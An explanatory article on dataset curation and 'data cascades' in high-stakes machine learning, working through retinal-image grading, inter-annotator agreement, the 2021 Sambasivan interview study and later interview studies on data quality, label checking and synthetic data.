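# Data cascades and unseen judgement in dataset curation for high-stakes AI

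## What dataset curation involves and where judgement enters

Dataset curation is the work of deciding what goes into a dataset and in what form. It covers collecting, selecting, cleaning, labelling, splitting and documenting data. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because most current systems rely on machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to many examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. If the examples lack a pattern, the finished system will often fail to recognise it. Curation also takes a lot of time. *The craft and coordination of data curation* (Thomer, Akmon and colleagues, 2022) repeats an estimate that making data fit for use can take up to 80% of a data scientist's day-to-day work.

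Several groups share this labour, which researchers call data work. Dataset practitioners build, clean or assess datasets as part of their job. Annotators label individual items, usually following instructions that someone else wrote. Domain experts, such as eye doctors or wildlife rangers, know the field where the system will be used. When a hospital, lender or welfare office uses the system, a poor decision by any of these groups can affect people who have never heard of the dataset. A data cascade occurs when the effects of such a decision compound and surface late.

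### One dataset, step by step

Suppose a team wants a model that flags diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, so that clinics without a specialist can decide whom to refer. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues trained such a model on more than 1.6 million photographs in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017). They used a five-step scale that runs from no disease to the most advanced ("proliferative") form.

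The team begins by choosing what to predict. The clinic wants to know whether a patient will lose sight without treatment, but a photograph does not contain that answer. The team therefore needs a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of the thing it wants to predict. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists examples from other fields, including cost of care as a proxy for medical need, re-arrest for reoffending, and supervisors' reviews for job performance. Krause and colleagues needed a proxy for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that doctors generally diagnose with stereoscopic images or a depth scan. They used hard exudates, small fatty deposits visible in an ordinary photograph. They counted deposits within two disc diameters of the centre in the set used for tuning the model, but within only one in the set used for validation (the disc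 is the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye). Krause and colleagues disclosed this difference in the notes to a table. A later user could not work out the rule from the labels alone, because either rule would produce a column of yes and no.

Next, the invented team collects data from four screening clinics that already own a suitable camera. No rule determines how many clinics the team should approach or which ones. A column for the clinic would partly record this decision, but the file would still have no rows for patients who never attend screening.

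Teams discard some photographs because they are too blurred or dark to grade. The cutoff depends on who is grading and how many images the project can do without. In the validation set of Krause and colleagues, 1,813 of 1,958 photographs were fully gradable, and the disease results cover only those. The researchers published both figures and also trained their model to predict whether an image was gradable. If a team deleted the other 145 without reporting it, the dataset would contain no trace of them, but clinic staff would still have to decide what to do when a patient's photograph could not be graded.

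Cleaning alters the items that remain. The team must decide whether dust in the photographs is a defect to retouch or part of what a clinic camera normally produces. Krause and colleagues found that dust spots and lens artefacts often resemble microaneurysms, the tiny bulges in blood vessels that can mark early disease, and were a common source of disagreement between graders. Retouching makes the photographs easier to grade, but the model then never trains on dust. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners for *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, and report that eye-disease models trained on noise-free images failed in use when small specks of dust appeared. If the team overwrites its originals, the retouching leaves no reliable trace.

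Annotators then label the photographs. One decision is whether to grade each photograph or each eye. In part of the data that Krause and colleagues used, graders had looked at three views of an eye together and given a single grade, which the researchers copied to all three images. They did this so that the model could train on more fields of view, and they acknowledged that the grade for the eye might not match the individual image. A photograph that shows no lesion can therefore carry the label "moderate". A careful user might suspect copying after seeing three identical grades in neighbouring rows, but three separate gradings could produce the same pattern.

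A team's ground truth is the set of labels it treats as correct for training and testing, whether or not they are correct. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2022) define the term in *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* and note that it does not imply that the labels consistently match real-world values.

### Agreement between annotators

Teams often check labels by measuring inter-annotator agreement, that is, how far annotators give the same labels to the same items. Raw agreement flatters them when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes out the agreement that one would expect by chance:

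κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two annotators might label the same 100 photographs, each marking 10 as diseased, with 5 photographs marked by both. They then agree on 5 diseased and 85 healthy photographs, so observed agreement is 0.90. If each had assigned 10 "diseased" labels at random, they would both label a given photograph diseased with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and healthy with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. According to Krause and colleagues, earlier studies of retinopathy grading reported values between 0.40 and 0.65, so the agreement in this example would not be unusual.

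Kappa measures consistency only. Two annotators who both mistake the same dust spot for a microaneurysm agree perfectly.

When annotators disagree, the team has to merge their labels into one. It can take a majority vote, let a senior colleague decide, or have the annotators discuss each case until they reach consensus (adjudication), which takes far more time. Krause and colleagues compared a majority vote of three retina specialists with the consensus the same three reached after discussion. The majority vote identified 88.1% of the cases that the consensus graded as moderate or worse. Of the 144 photographs with a consensus grade of "moderate", 22 had been graded "no disease" by majority vote. The specialists also found that the written definitions were unclear in places, for example on whether numerous haemorrhages near the centre of the retina meant moderate or severe disease, and they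 had to refine the definitions as they went. A finished file normally holds one grade per photograph, so users can't tell a unanimous grade from a contested one unless the team keeps the individual votes.

### Splitting, documenting and fitness for use

The team now splits the data into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which is used to measure its performance. It can split by photograph, patient, clinic or date. Splitting by photograph is risky because two pictures of the same eye may end up in different sets. Krause and colleagues kept each patient's images in one set and took their validation images from a separate period, though from the same screening network that supplied much of the training data. The team records the split as a column or a pair of folders, but usually not the reason for it.

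Documentation comes last in this account, although good practice would start it first. The team has to decide which of its earlier decisions to record, even if it uses a standard form such as a datasheet. A record of provenance does not solve this by itself. *Data quality for analytics and machine learning* (ISO/IEC, 2024) defines provenance as information on a dataset's origin, derivation or generation, proof of its authenticity, or a record of its ownership. A team could satisfy that definition without mentioning the discarded photographs or the two-disc rule.

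No general rule settles these decisions, mainly because the right answer depends on what the data are for. Sharp, dust-free photographs suit a textbook but are a poor basis for judging a screening tool in a dusty clinic. This idea, that data quality is quality for a stated purpose, is called fitness for use. Wang and Strong (1996), in *Beyond accuracy*, took the phrase from the literature on product quality and surveyed people who used data at work about which attributes mattered to them. Accuracy ranked at the top, but the resulting framework also included whether the data suited the task. It still kept a category of "intrinsic" quality, which data possess in their own right. The newer ISO/IEC standard defines data quality as data meeting an organisation's requirements "for a specified context", and this basic definition has no intrinsic category.

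### What makes a data problem a cascade

Sambasivan and colleagues define data cascades as compounding events that start from data issues, have negative effects downstream and create technical debt over time. They add that cascades are hard to see while they develop and that early intervention could often prevent them.

The invented team can easily produce a data cascade. It edits the dust out of its photographs before annotation. The annotators agree well on the clean images, and the team takes the high kappa as proof of quality. The test score is also high, so the clinics cut back on manual review. Months later, the specialist hospital notices that many healthy patients are referred because of dirty lenses. By then the original photographs are gone and the annotators' contract has ended, so the team has to collect the data again.

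A single data error becomes a cascade only when people make further decisions that depend on it. On its own, a photograph with the wrong grade affects training slightly, and anyone who finds it can correct the grade.

The old programming phrase "garbage in, garbage out" is closer, but it leaves out the delay and the chain of reasonable decisions between bad input and bad output. It also suggests that someone could have recognised the input as bad, whereas the retouched photographs were excellent by ordinary standards.

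Drift is a change in the incoming data after deployment, for instance when a clinic buys a new camera. The dataset may have been adequate when the model went live. Drift can set off a data cascade, and *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan, 2021) discusses dust and fingerprints on live images under the heading of drift. But a cascade can also start without drift. If the lenses were dusty from the first day, a monitor that looks for changes after launch won't detect the problem, because the data hasn't changed.

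Technical debt is a metaphor that the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 for the long-term costs of moving quickly in software. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, argued that machine learning is especially prone to it, because data create dependencies that are harder to trace than those in code. A compiler can list which parts of a program rely on which others, while comparable tools for data are far less common. One of their examples is an input signal with a calibration fault. The model adjusts itself to the fault during training, another team later repairs the signal without notice, and the model's behaviour suddenly changes. Debt of this kind falls on whoever maintains the system, and a team may take it on deliberately for good reasons. A cascade may leave such debt behind, but it can also harm patients, which no maintenance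 budget records. (The "correction cascades" that Sculley and colleagues describe are something else: stacks of models in which each one corrects the output of the one below.)

### Why the test set does not catch it

A test set cannot expose this sort of flaw before a patient is affected if the same people prepared it in the same way as the training data. The ISO/IEC vocabulary specifies only that test data be disjoint from the data used for training and validation. A random split of the retouched photographs meets that condition but puts no dusty photographs in either part, so the test score does not depend on how the model handles dust.

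Flawed test labels can lead a team to choose the worse of two models. Suppose 100 patients in the test set have disease that needs referral, and the majority vote has marked 12 of them as healthy, which is about the rate Krause and colleagues found. Ignoring false alarms among other patients, a model that has learned the annotators' habits exactly will flag 88 of the 100 and get a perfect score. A better model that flags all 100 will score lower, because 12 of its correct referrals will be counted as false alarms.

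Krause and colleagues provide a real, milder example. They scored the same models against both sets of labels using the area under the curve, where 1 means the model separates diseased from healthy images perfectly and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. An earlier model retrained on higher-resolution images scored 0.978 against the majority vote and 0.960 against the consensus. Their final model scored 0.986 against both. These gaps are small, and because the same three specialists produced both sets of labels, neither comparison would reveal an error that all three shared. Finding such an error requires evidence from outside the process, such as a different panel, a depth scan or the patients' later health.

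Sambasivan and colleagues distinguish goodness of fit from goodness of data. Goodness of fit is how well a model matches its dataset, which can be estimated with a held-out test set. Goodness of data is how well the dataset matches the world, and they found no standard measure for it.

### Invisible work

Most of the decisions above leave little or no trace, and often neither do the people who made them. Sociologists call this kind of work invisible, meaning that a result depends on it but the people who use the result do not record, credit or notice it. Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, argued that no work is inherently visible or invisible. People see work through indicators, such as a finished object or a changed state of affairs, and these indicators vary with the context.

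Thomer and colleagues take three forms of invisible work from that article, and all three could occur in the eye-disease project. In the first, the product is visible but the worker is not, as when an annotator's grades fill a column but the annotator's name appears nowhere. In the second, colleagues know the worker but overlook the work, as when everybody on the team knows an engineer but takes their months of data cleaning for granted. In the third, both are invisible because of the indicators an organisation has chosen. For example, if the project reports only the number of images and the test score, it leaves out the hours spent on adjudication and the people who did it.

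Curation is harder to notice when it is done well. A user who opens a tidy file sees consistent columns and no sign of the inconsistencies that a curator removed, while failures get noticed. Thomer and colleagues add that diagrams of curation as a fixed sequence of steps, which are meant to give the work recognition, can make it look like routine that anyone could perform. The sequence in this section has the same weakness, because real teams move back and forth between steps. A disagreement over labels, for example, may send them back to the question of what to predict.

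Researchers have studied these hidden decisions in several ways. Interviews can establish what practitioners say they do and what they believe went wrong, but not how often it happens across the industry. Learning what people actually do when a photograph is ambiguous or a deadline is close requires field observation. Audits of published datasets and their documentation can show what is missing or mislabelled, but not necessarily why. Experiments change one data decision, hold the rest constant and measure how much the result changes. Case reports trace a failure in a deployed system back to its data, usually with hindsight. Trials of remedies test whether a different practice would have helped.

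## The 2021 interview study that named data cascades

The idea of a data cascade came from interviews that Sambasivan and colleagues, a team of six at Google Research, conducted remotely between May and July 2020. They interviewed 53 people who were building AI for purposes such as diagnosing cancer, allocating loans, detecting landslides and protecting wildlife. The researchers chose fields like these because poor data there can injure people or animals, and because the projects often run in places with few ready-made datasets. Each interview lasted about 75 minutes and covered where the data came from, how the participant judged its quality, what effects data problems had later, who was accountable and what kind of work was rewarded.

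### Who took part and how the researchers counted

Twenty-three participants worked in India or mainly on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa, including 10 in Nigeria. There were 45 men and 8 women. Twenty-eight participants came from startups, 16 from large companies and 9 from universities. Health was the largest field, with 19 people. All were technical leads, founders or developers. None were annotators, nurses or wildlife patrollers, although such people appear in many of the stories.

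Sambasivan and colleagues recruited through developer communities, mailing lists, professional networks and personal contacts. They used purposive sampling, choosing people with relevant experience rather than sampling at random. They also followed referrals from participants and kept recruiting until new interviews added little. Two team members independently read all the material and proposed categories, which the group refined in discussion. To produce percentages, the researchers marked the triggers, impacts and signals that each participant described in the transcripts. They did not measure agreement between coders.

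By this count, 49 of the 53 participants (92%) had experienced at least one data cascade, and 24 (45.3%) had experienced two or more. The consequences ranged from wasting time to harming the communities that a system was meant to help.

### Four types of cascade

Sambasivan and colleagues sorted the cascades into four types. The head counts below are calculated from their published percentages. The counts add up to 80 because one person could report several types.

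| Type of cascade | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | US (16) | How teams usually found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with a messy physical world | 29 (54.7%) | 13 | 6 | 10 | Poor performance after deployment |
| Too little domain expertise | 23 (43.4%) | 11 | 8 | 4 | Poor performance, or talking to experts afterwards |
| Conflicting rewards | 17 (32.1%) | 7 | 8 | 2 | Poor performance, or damaged relations with partners |
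| Poor documentation across organisations | 11 (20.8%) | 4 | 5 | 2 | Manual review, mostly by chance |

Teams often collected training data under controlled conditions and then ran the model on live data from cameras and sensors. Three quarters of participants relied on hardware to capture data. Two practitioners in India described cameras that detect traffic violations. Bad weather can move such a camera, and even a very slight movement made detection fail. The specks of dust that made eye-disease models fail are the same type of problem. So are drops of oil or water on medical images, which a model can mistake for cancer.

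The surroundings can also change while the equipment works properly. One American team detected landslides by comparing images from before and after an event, and its model mistook new houses, new roads and growing vegetation for landslides. People's behaviour can change too. A US researcher recalled that one user of a medication tracker for older adults switched off the phone's sensors, stopped recording and died a few days later. The model could not account for this behaviour, and the researcher worried that in mental health work a gap in the data like this might be the most important signal. Cascades that began with the physical world took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared in live use. Some caused the model to fail completely or the project to be abandoned.

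Problems arose when developers without domain expertise had to decide what counted as correct, which data to throw away or whether a sample was representative. A conservation practitioner in India had deployed a model that predicted where poachers would strike. Patrollers told the developers that the predicted locations were wrong. After working more closely with the patrollers, the developers learned that most poaching attacks were missing from their data. If the patrollers had followed the model, they would have concentrated their limited staff in some areas and left others open to poachers.

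Even experts' labels can be unreliable. A practitioner in India who worked on credit assessment estimated that 10–15% of the past insurance decisions in the training data were wrong. Nobody could go back and correct them, and two assessors might well disagree about the correct decision. Developers usually approached domain experts only after a model had gone wrong, when repairs meant collecting more data, improving labels or adding new data sources.

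Incentives conflict when one group does the extra work and another benefits. An American wildlife project needed a position from field staff every five minutes, but they often forgot to reset their GPS app, which then recorded only once an hour and made the data useless for the model. In an Indian health project, between a quarter and nearly a third of the recordings doctors made were shorter than ten minutes, too short to analyse. Nurses, patrollers and farmers typically did this work on top of their ordinary jobs and without adequate pay. A startup founder described talking to a community health worker who earned 3,000 rupees a month and had stopped making an effort because collecting good data had never led to a raise. Payment did not reliably solve the problem. Some field workers paid per task invented data, and high payments sometimes led people to collect too much of one thing, which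 skewed the dataset.

Poor documentation causes problems when data pass from one organisation to another. A robotics practitioner in the US lost four months of medical data because metadata were missing and collaborators had changed the schema (the structure and meaning of the fields) without understanding the context. In a clean-energy project, the developers had to guess the timestamps of power plant records, and the guesses did not match the satellite data. Someone who inherits a file usually cannot check such an assumption the way the sensor's owner could. Teams tended to notice these faults by luck, while looking through individual records.

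The regional differences look large, but the samples are too small to separate the effect of the region from the effect of the project. Eight of 14 participants in Africa reported conflicting rewards, compared with 2 of 16 in the US, and a single person shifts the African share by seven percentage points. Part of the gap may be because American teams relied less on field partners, which left fewer opportunities for conflict with them. Sambasivan and colleagues report that American teams mostly used existing satellite, sensor and public data, while most teams in India and Africa collected their own through field partners. The projects also differed, with more ecology, climate and well-being in the American group and more small loans, healthcare and farming elsewhere.

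### Why participants thought it happened

Sambasivan and colleagues trace all four types to conventional AI development practices, which undervalue data and are poorly suited to high-stakes fields. Their paper's title, "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work", comes from a health practitioner in India. New models lead to publications, citations and jobs, while improvements to a dataset are hard to track and seldom rewarded. Startups faced pressure from deadlines and investors. Clients, especially in price-sensitive markets, did not want to pay for careful data collection and annotation but expected very high performance. Some practitioners responded by tuning their models to look good in demonstrations.

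Gaps in training made matters worse. Courses taught students how to choose and fit models, mostly on small, clean datasets prepared by somebody else. They rarely covered how to design data collection, write instructions for annotators or deal with live data. Yet 74% of participants (39 people) had to collect data from scratch. Many admitted they were unprepared for this, and some gave up on projects as a result. Borrowing data was also risky. One clean-energy practitioner trained a model on satellite images of the north-eastern United States but could not use it at the intended site because the terrain, clouds and pollution were different.

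Teams also lacked a direct way to see that their data were bad. They judged a project by its model's accuracy or F1 score, which combines the share of the model's alarms that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. These metrics measure goodness of fit and are available only once a model exists. To measure goodness of data, Sambasivan writes, a team would need to measure how accurately and completely the data represent the phenomenon (fidelity) and how well they explain things related to it (validity). Researchers had begun working on such measures by 2021, but few AI teams used them.

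Some invented numbers for the poaching model illustrate the difference. Suppose poachers strike 100 times in a season, and patrols, which keep close to the roads, record 30 of the attacks. A model that correctly predicts 27 of those 30 has found 90% of the recorded attacks, but if it misses the 70 unrecorded ones, it has found only 27% of the total. The team can calculate the 90% from its own data, but to calculate the 27% it would need a separate survey or people who know the forest. A better algorithm might predict all 30 recorded attacks without finding any of the other 70.

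This part of the explanation is the most secure because it does not depend on anyone's memory of a project. It explains why a cascade can stay hidden during development, but not how often one begins. Sambasivan and colleagues also connect it to rewards, since people find it hard to improve something they cannot measure.

### Teams that avoided or limited the damage

Some participants reported better outcomes. Two aquaculture practitioners collected data in a rare Nordic ocean environment. They wrote a curation plan in advance and took detailed field notes, including the time of a lunch break. When a problem with the data came up later, the note about lunch helped them diagnose it and save a large part of the dataset. Sambasivan and colleagues do not describe the fault, but an unexplained pause in a recording could look like a broken sensor to someone who had not been on the boat.

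In an Indian health project, the developers gave their field partners live indicators of data quality, and the partners began to notice problems while still collecting data. Other teams left noisy images in the training data, or added noise, so the model would learn to handle it. A few monitored incoming data closely and retrained their models when performance dropped.

The teams with the fewest cascades checked their work in small steps, ran models often, worked closely with domain experts and field partners, kept clear documentation and monitored live data. Much of this resembles good practice in software engineering, such as peer review and clearly assigned roles. Sambasivan and colleagues do not report how many teams worked this way, and they do not separately describe the four participants who had experienced no cascades. They acknowledge that careful habits depend on resources outside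 a team's control, including money, time, stable regulations and access to experts.

### How much the interviews can establish

In their abstract, Sambasivan and colleagues call data cascades "pervasive (92% prevalence)". Prevalence normally means the share of a defined population that has some condition, but here it means the share of the 53 people interviewed. The researchers found them through networks and referrals, so the usual margin of error for a random sample, which would put the true figure between about 82% and 97%, does not apply. The direction of any bias is unclear. Someone with a good story about bad data may be more willing to spend 75 minutes on the subject, while a founder may prefer to keep quiet about a failure, and people whose projects collapsed may have left the field.

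The 92% figure is also a share of people, not systems. Sambasivan and colleagues attribute some accounts to two or three participants jointly, so 53 people may not mean 53 separate projects. The consequences could be as mild as lost time, so the figure is not a rate of failed systems or harmed patients. Most engineers in any field could probably remember an early mistake that caused them a lot of work later.

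Another weakness lies in the coding, for which Sambasivan and colleagues report no agreement score. They justify the omission by citing *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019). McDonald and colleagues estimated that only about one in nine qualitative papers at two leading conferences on human–computer interaction reported such a score, and they accept that researchers do not need one when they code to develop themes. However, they see a strong argument for using one when findings depend on frequency counts. The justification therefore applies to the four types of cascade, which are themes, but not to the percentages.

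To identify a cascade in a transcript, the coder has to decide whether the trouble began with data, whether its effects compounded and whether the early event really caused the late one. That is harder than the simple yes-or-no judgements for which McDonald and colleagues think one coder is generally enough. If a second coder had rejected five of the 49 cases, the headline figure would have fallen to 83%, which would hardly change the message. Rejections would matter more in the smaller categories. Losing five of the 11 documentation cases, for example, would cut that share from 20.8% to 11.3%.

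The causal chains are interviewees' own accounts, often given long after the event. Pandemic travel restrictions prevented the researchers from watching anyone work, and they did not interview the field staff whom developers blamed. Two other interview studies suggest that these limits matter a good deal. For *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 developers who built AI for low-resource settings. These developers tended to treat domain experts as mere data collectors, and they blamed poor data on experts they saw as corrupt, lazy or unwilling to follow instructions.

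*When is Machine Learning Data Good?* (Thakkar, Ismail and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 23 frontline health workers in India, 13 of the data stewards who processed their records and 10 machine learning developers. The developers complained of missing rows and empty fields. The health workers explained that some villages were hard or dangerous to reach, some families refused to take part and some upper-caste households would not admit a worker from an oppressed caste. They also deliberately left out what women confided in them about missed periods, domestic abuse and alcoholic partners, memorising it instead of writing it on a form. Tasks with larger payments also produced more data. A developer who saw only the finished file might have put all of this down to careless work. An explanation such as "conflicting rewards" may therefore correctly identify a gap in the data but give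 the wrong reason for it.

The study also had no comparison group. To show that undervaluing data causes cascades, researchers would need to compare teams that undervalue data with similar teams that do not. Nearly everyone in this sample had met a cascade, so there was little to compare. The teams with the fewest cascades may have done well because of their habits, but they may also have had more money, easier problems or better partners. Some evidence suggests that cascades can happen without neglect. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners, most of them in the car industry, and heard about data problems that spread even in mature development environments, because a defect becomes hard to trace once a model has absorbed it. Their sample is also small, and they do not claim to know how often this happens.

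The claim that cascades are "often avoidable" relies on hindsight. After a failure, people can usually point to a decision that, made differently, would have prevented it. At the time, that decision was one of hundreds, most of which turned out not to matter. The aquaculture team could not have known that it would need the time of a lunch break. It had to take notes routinely, and one note happened to rescue the data. Whether this habit is worth the effort depends on how often such rescues occur, which can't be estimated from interviews about remembered successes. Even a careful team could not have controlled some of the triggers, such as a pandemic that changes people's behaviour within weeks. Sambasivan and colleagues recommend better teaching, more credit for data work and closer partnerships with domain experts, but they did not test whether any of these would reduce the number of cascades.

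Several of their claims hold up despite all this. Practitioners in different fields and on three continents described early data decisions whose effects stayed hidden and later caused serious problems, and they are very unlikely to have all misread their own projects. The four types are a useful list of places to look for trouble, although their order of frequency may differ elsewhere. The argument about goodness of fit doesn't depend on the interviews. The evidence does not support 92% as a rate for the industry or show how many cascades better practice would have prevented.

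The account of rewards still holds as a description of what developers experience. The ten developers whom Thakkar and colleagues interviewed gave much the same account. They had trained on high-quality datasets, received no direct credit for routine data work, and felt pressure to choose problems with technical depth over easier ones that might have helped more people. This support is only partly independent, because Sambasivan also co-authored that study and the interviews took place over almost the same months.

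## Later interviews on quality standards and institutional support

Five sets of interviews published between 2022 and 2026 give a more mixed picture than earlier studies did of whether practitioners share criteria for good data and get help from their institutions. Sambasivan and colleagues had described AI teams with no standard way to measure how well data match the world, and employers and clients who rarely rewarded careful data work. Accounts like theirs have led to the broader claims that practitioners share no criteria for good data and get little institutional help, and some researchers now treat both claims as established. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), whose interviews are among the five sets, cite earlier studies in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* for the view that people who make decisions about datasets often lack recognition, support and shared criteria.

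The five studies cover different kinds of work. Qian, Reif and Kahng interviewed colleagues at Google who prepare or assess text for large language models, the systems behind chatbots (*Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, 2024). Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed people who had tried to build fair datasets, for example by collecting images from countries that most collections barely cover (*A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, 2024). Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed people who create or reuse safety-test datasets, which are collections of prompts designed to draw harmful answers from a language model so that developers can find its weaknesses. The other two studies are by Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan and by Gopinath and colleagues.

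| Study | People interviewed | Setting | Date | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan | 68 AI developers | Projects for low-resource settings | Published 2022 | Developers treated domain experts as data collectors |
| Qian and colleagues | 10 dataset practitioners | Google | Published 2024 | Quality was everyone's top priority, but there was little agreement on what it meant |
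| Zhao and colleagues | 30 dataset curators | 23 at universities, 19 in Northern America | November 2023 to March 2024 | Obstacles arose at every stage of curation and at five levels, from the individual to society |
| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | 22 creators and reusers of safety-test datasets | Eight countries, mostly universities | Published 2026 | Many took their definition of harm from older datasets and rarely questioned it |
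| Gopinath and colleagues | 16 practitioners | Nine organisations, with 9 of the 16 people in automotive AI | April to June 2026 | People judged data by a specific use, but nobody owned the chain from data to behaviour |

None of these samples is random. Zhao and colleagues contacted 204 people, of whom 95 did not reply, 51 declined and 28 did not qualify. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 76 people, starting with those whose datasets and papers had the most downloads and citations. Twenty-two accepted, 15 of them PhD students. Only 3 of the 16 people invited from industry accepted. As with the 2021 interviews, self-selection may have skewed the results.

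Small samples are also a poor guide to how common a practice is, even when everyone gives the same answer. All ten participants at Google said they checked data by scanning spreadsheets. Even if Qian and colleagues had chosen them at random, the true share of practitioners who work this way could be well below 100%. If it were 74%, ten random picks would all work this way about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

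The five studies are also not all independent tests of the 2021 findings, since Sambasivan co-wrote one. Zhao and colleagues began their coding with a list of challenges from earlier literature, which would have made familiar problems easier to find. They also asked directly about challenges and trade-offs, although they had a follow-up question for anyone who couldn't think of a challenge.

### How practitioners decide that data are good

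All ten practitioners at Google said that assessing data quality was their biggest challenge. One described reading the first ten examples in a file and then perhaps a few from the middle. Seven also wrote their own code in notebooks, documents that combine code with its results. A few used other tools, such as a program that scores text for toxicity, but Qian and colleagues found no third method in general use.

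If 5% of the examples in a dataset are faulty, a spot check of ten random examples will include no faulty ones about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The first ten rows of a file are not a random sample, since files often keep data in collection order. Participants admitted that they relied on intuition, and someone who is free to look anywhere can easily find what they expected. They also stressed that the spreadsheet was their own habit and not best practice, and suggested that other people probably used something more sophisticated. If most practitioners believe this about their colleagues, few will complain that a standard is missing.

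Model developers in the same study looked at training data only when a model's output surprised them. One said that the modelling side assumed the data team had already fixed everything. Developers who work this way catch faults with strange effects, but they would probably miss a fault that makes the model slightly worse for a small group of users.

In the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, ten of the 22 participants reused existing datasets to build safety tests. Some had few alternatives, and at least one chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which allowed a fair comparison. Each dataset came with its own list of harms, so reusing one meant adopting its standards. Participants also applied their own priorities when they sampled from a dataset. One chose mostly prompts about illegal activity because he considered fake news about celebrities less serious.

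Some participants did question the data they had borrowed. One removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used test, because the labels did not match his understanding of copyright. Another noticed that many of the harmful actions in the BeaverTails dataset were the same action in different words. These corrections were sensible, but each depended on one person noticing a problem, and anyone who later downloaded the original file would get the uncorrected version.

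Participants who built datasets from scratch had to make such decisions themselves. One team working on social stigmas asked people for examples and read papers, then kept only the examples that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Eight participants had people check results, but most in the study had no specific criteria for choosing annotators. One described his annotators as well educated, with graduate degrees and good English. No participant had worked with experts from outside computer science on these tests, although one had struggled to judge prompts about cannabis because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked.

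This partly supports the first claim, but these communities do have some standards, and curators sometimes find that the standards hinder their work. According to Zhao and colleagues, reviewers of a paper may still ask for a measure of inter-annotator agreement and take a low score as a sign of poor data. For a dataset about offensive language, the curator may want to record that disagreement, which a majority vote would erase. Another participant described quality filters that removed African-American vernacular because it was not "perfect English".

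Written guidance on fair datasets also exists, but participants knew little of it, perhaps because much of it appeared outside the main machine learning conferences. One participant could not remember seeing any. In such cases the community has criteria, but people either don't know them or apply the wrong ones for the task.

### When a model checks the labels

Manual checks become impossible when a dataset is very large, so some teams let a model look for bad labels. An automotive engineer described one such process to Gopinath and colleagues. The data came from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. A script could not detect a lane marking in the wrong place, and there were too many recordings for people to review. The process works like this:

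1. Annotators mark features such as lane lines in the recordings.
2. The team trains a first model on those labels.
3. The model makes its own predictions for all the recordings, and a program calculates the loss, which measures how far each prediction is from the annotator's label.
4. The team takes an unusually high loss as a sign that the label is wrong, and has someone redo it.
5. The team trains the next model on the revised labels.

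This works well when errors are rare and scattered. Suppose 1,000 recordings show a faded lane line and annotators misplaced the line in 20 of them, each in a different way. The model learns the usual position from the other 980, so the 20 bad labels stand out.

Now suppose the instructions didn't cover faded lines, and annotators left them out of 950 recordings and marked them correctly in only 50. The model learns to leave them out too. Its predictions match the 950 wrong labels, which get a low loss and pass the check. The 50 correct labels get a high loss and go back for revision. If the people who revise them follow the same instructions, they may delete the only correct labels for faded lines.

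A high loss can also mean that a scene is rare or difficult and that its label is fine. Someone still has to look.

Gopinath and colleagues call this arrangement circular because judging whether the data are good requires judging the checker's data. Their argument is sound, but they do not measure how many bad labels get through in practice. They also acknowledge that the method finds errors on a scale no human team could manage, so a company that uses it may still have far better labels than one that checks a few recordings by hand. A team could estimate how many bad labels the method misses by having people examine a random sample of the low-loss recordings, as long as those people had better instructions than the original annotators.

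Safety testers face the same circularity when they choose their data. One participant interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful text, to search existing conversations. He then kept only the prompts whose answers a second program, Llama Guard, classified as harmful. The test would therefore miss any type of harm that either tool failed to recognise, and a language model could score perfectly while still producing that harm.

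Many participants also used language models to judge the answers. One had organised a competition that produced more than two million chats, far too many for people to read. Another used three automated evaluators to make his results more robust, and found that the score for the same prompt could vary between runs. Repeated runs would reveal that inconsistency, but not a mistake that all three evaluators shared. A third participant complained that researchers do not examine how good these judges are before using them.

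### Synthetic data and agent memory

Models now produce data as well as check it. Synthetic data are examples generated by a model or simulator rather than recorded from the world. A participant who worked on decentralised AI warned Gopinath and colleagues that if a generator starts from a few real samples, everything it makes will lie close to those samples. Suppose a team has 20 photographs of a rare road sign, all taken in daylight, and generates 20,000 variations. The dataset is a thousand times larger, but a model trained on it may still learn little about how the sign looks at night or how to tell it from a similar sign. One of the curators whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed had the same objection, that synthetic data might fill in some missing points but would not change the underlying distribution.

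Synthetic data can also be the better choice. One participant in the 2026 interviews trusted synthetic depth measurements more than real outdoor ones, because the real ones were unreliable. Another used artificial scenarios to cover events too rare to record. Because real data is not always better, a team needs to know whether each item was recorded or generated, who or what labelled it, and whether a person has checked it.

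Participants also applied different thresholds to training and validation data. Being stricter about validation makes sense because a model may still learn something useful from an imperfect synthetic scene, but a test made only of synthetic scenes only measures how well the model performs in simulation.

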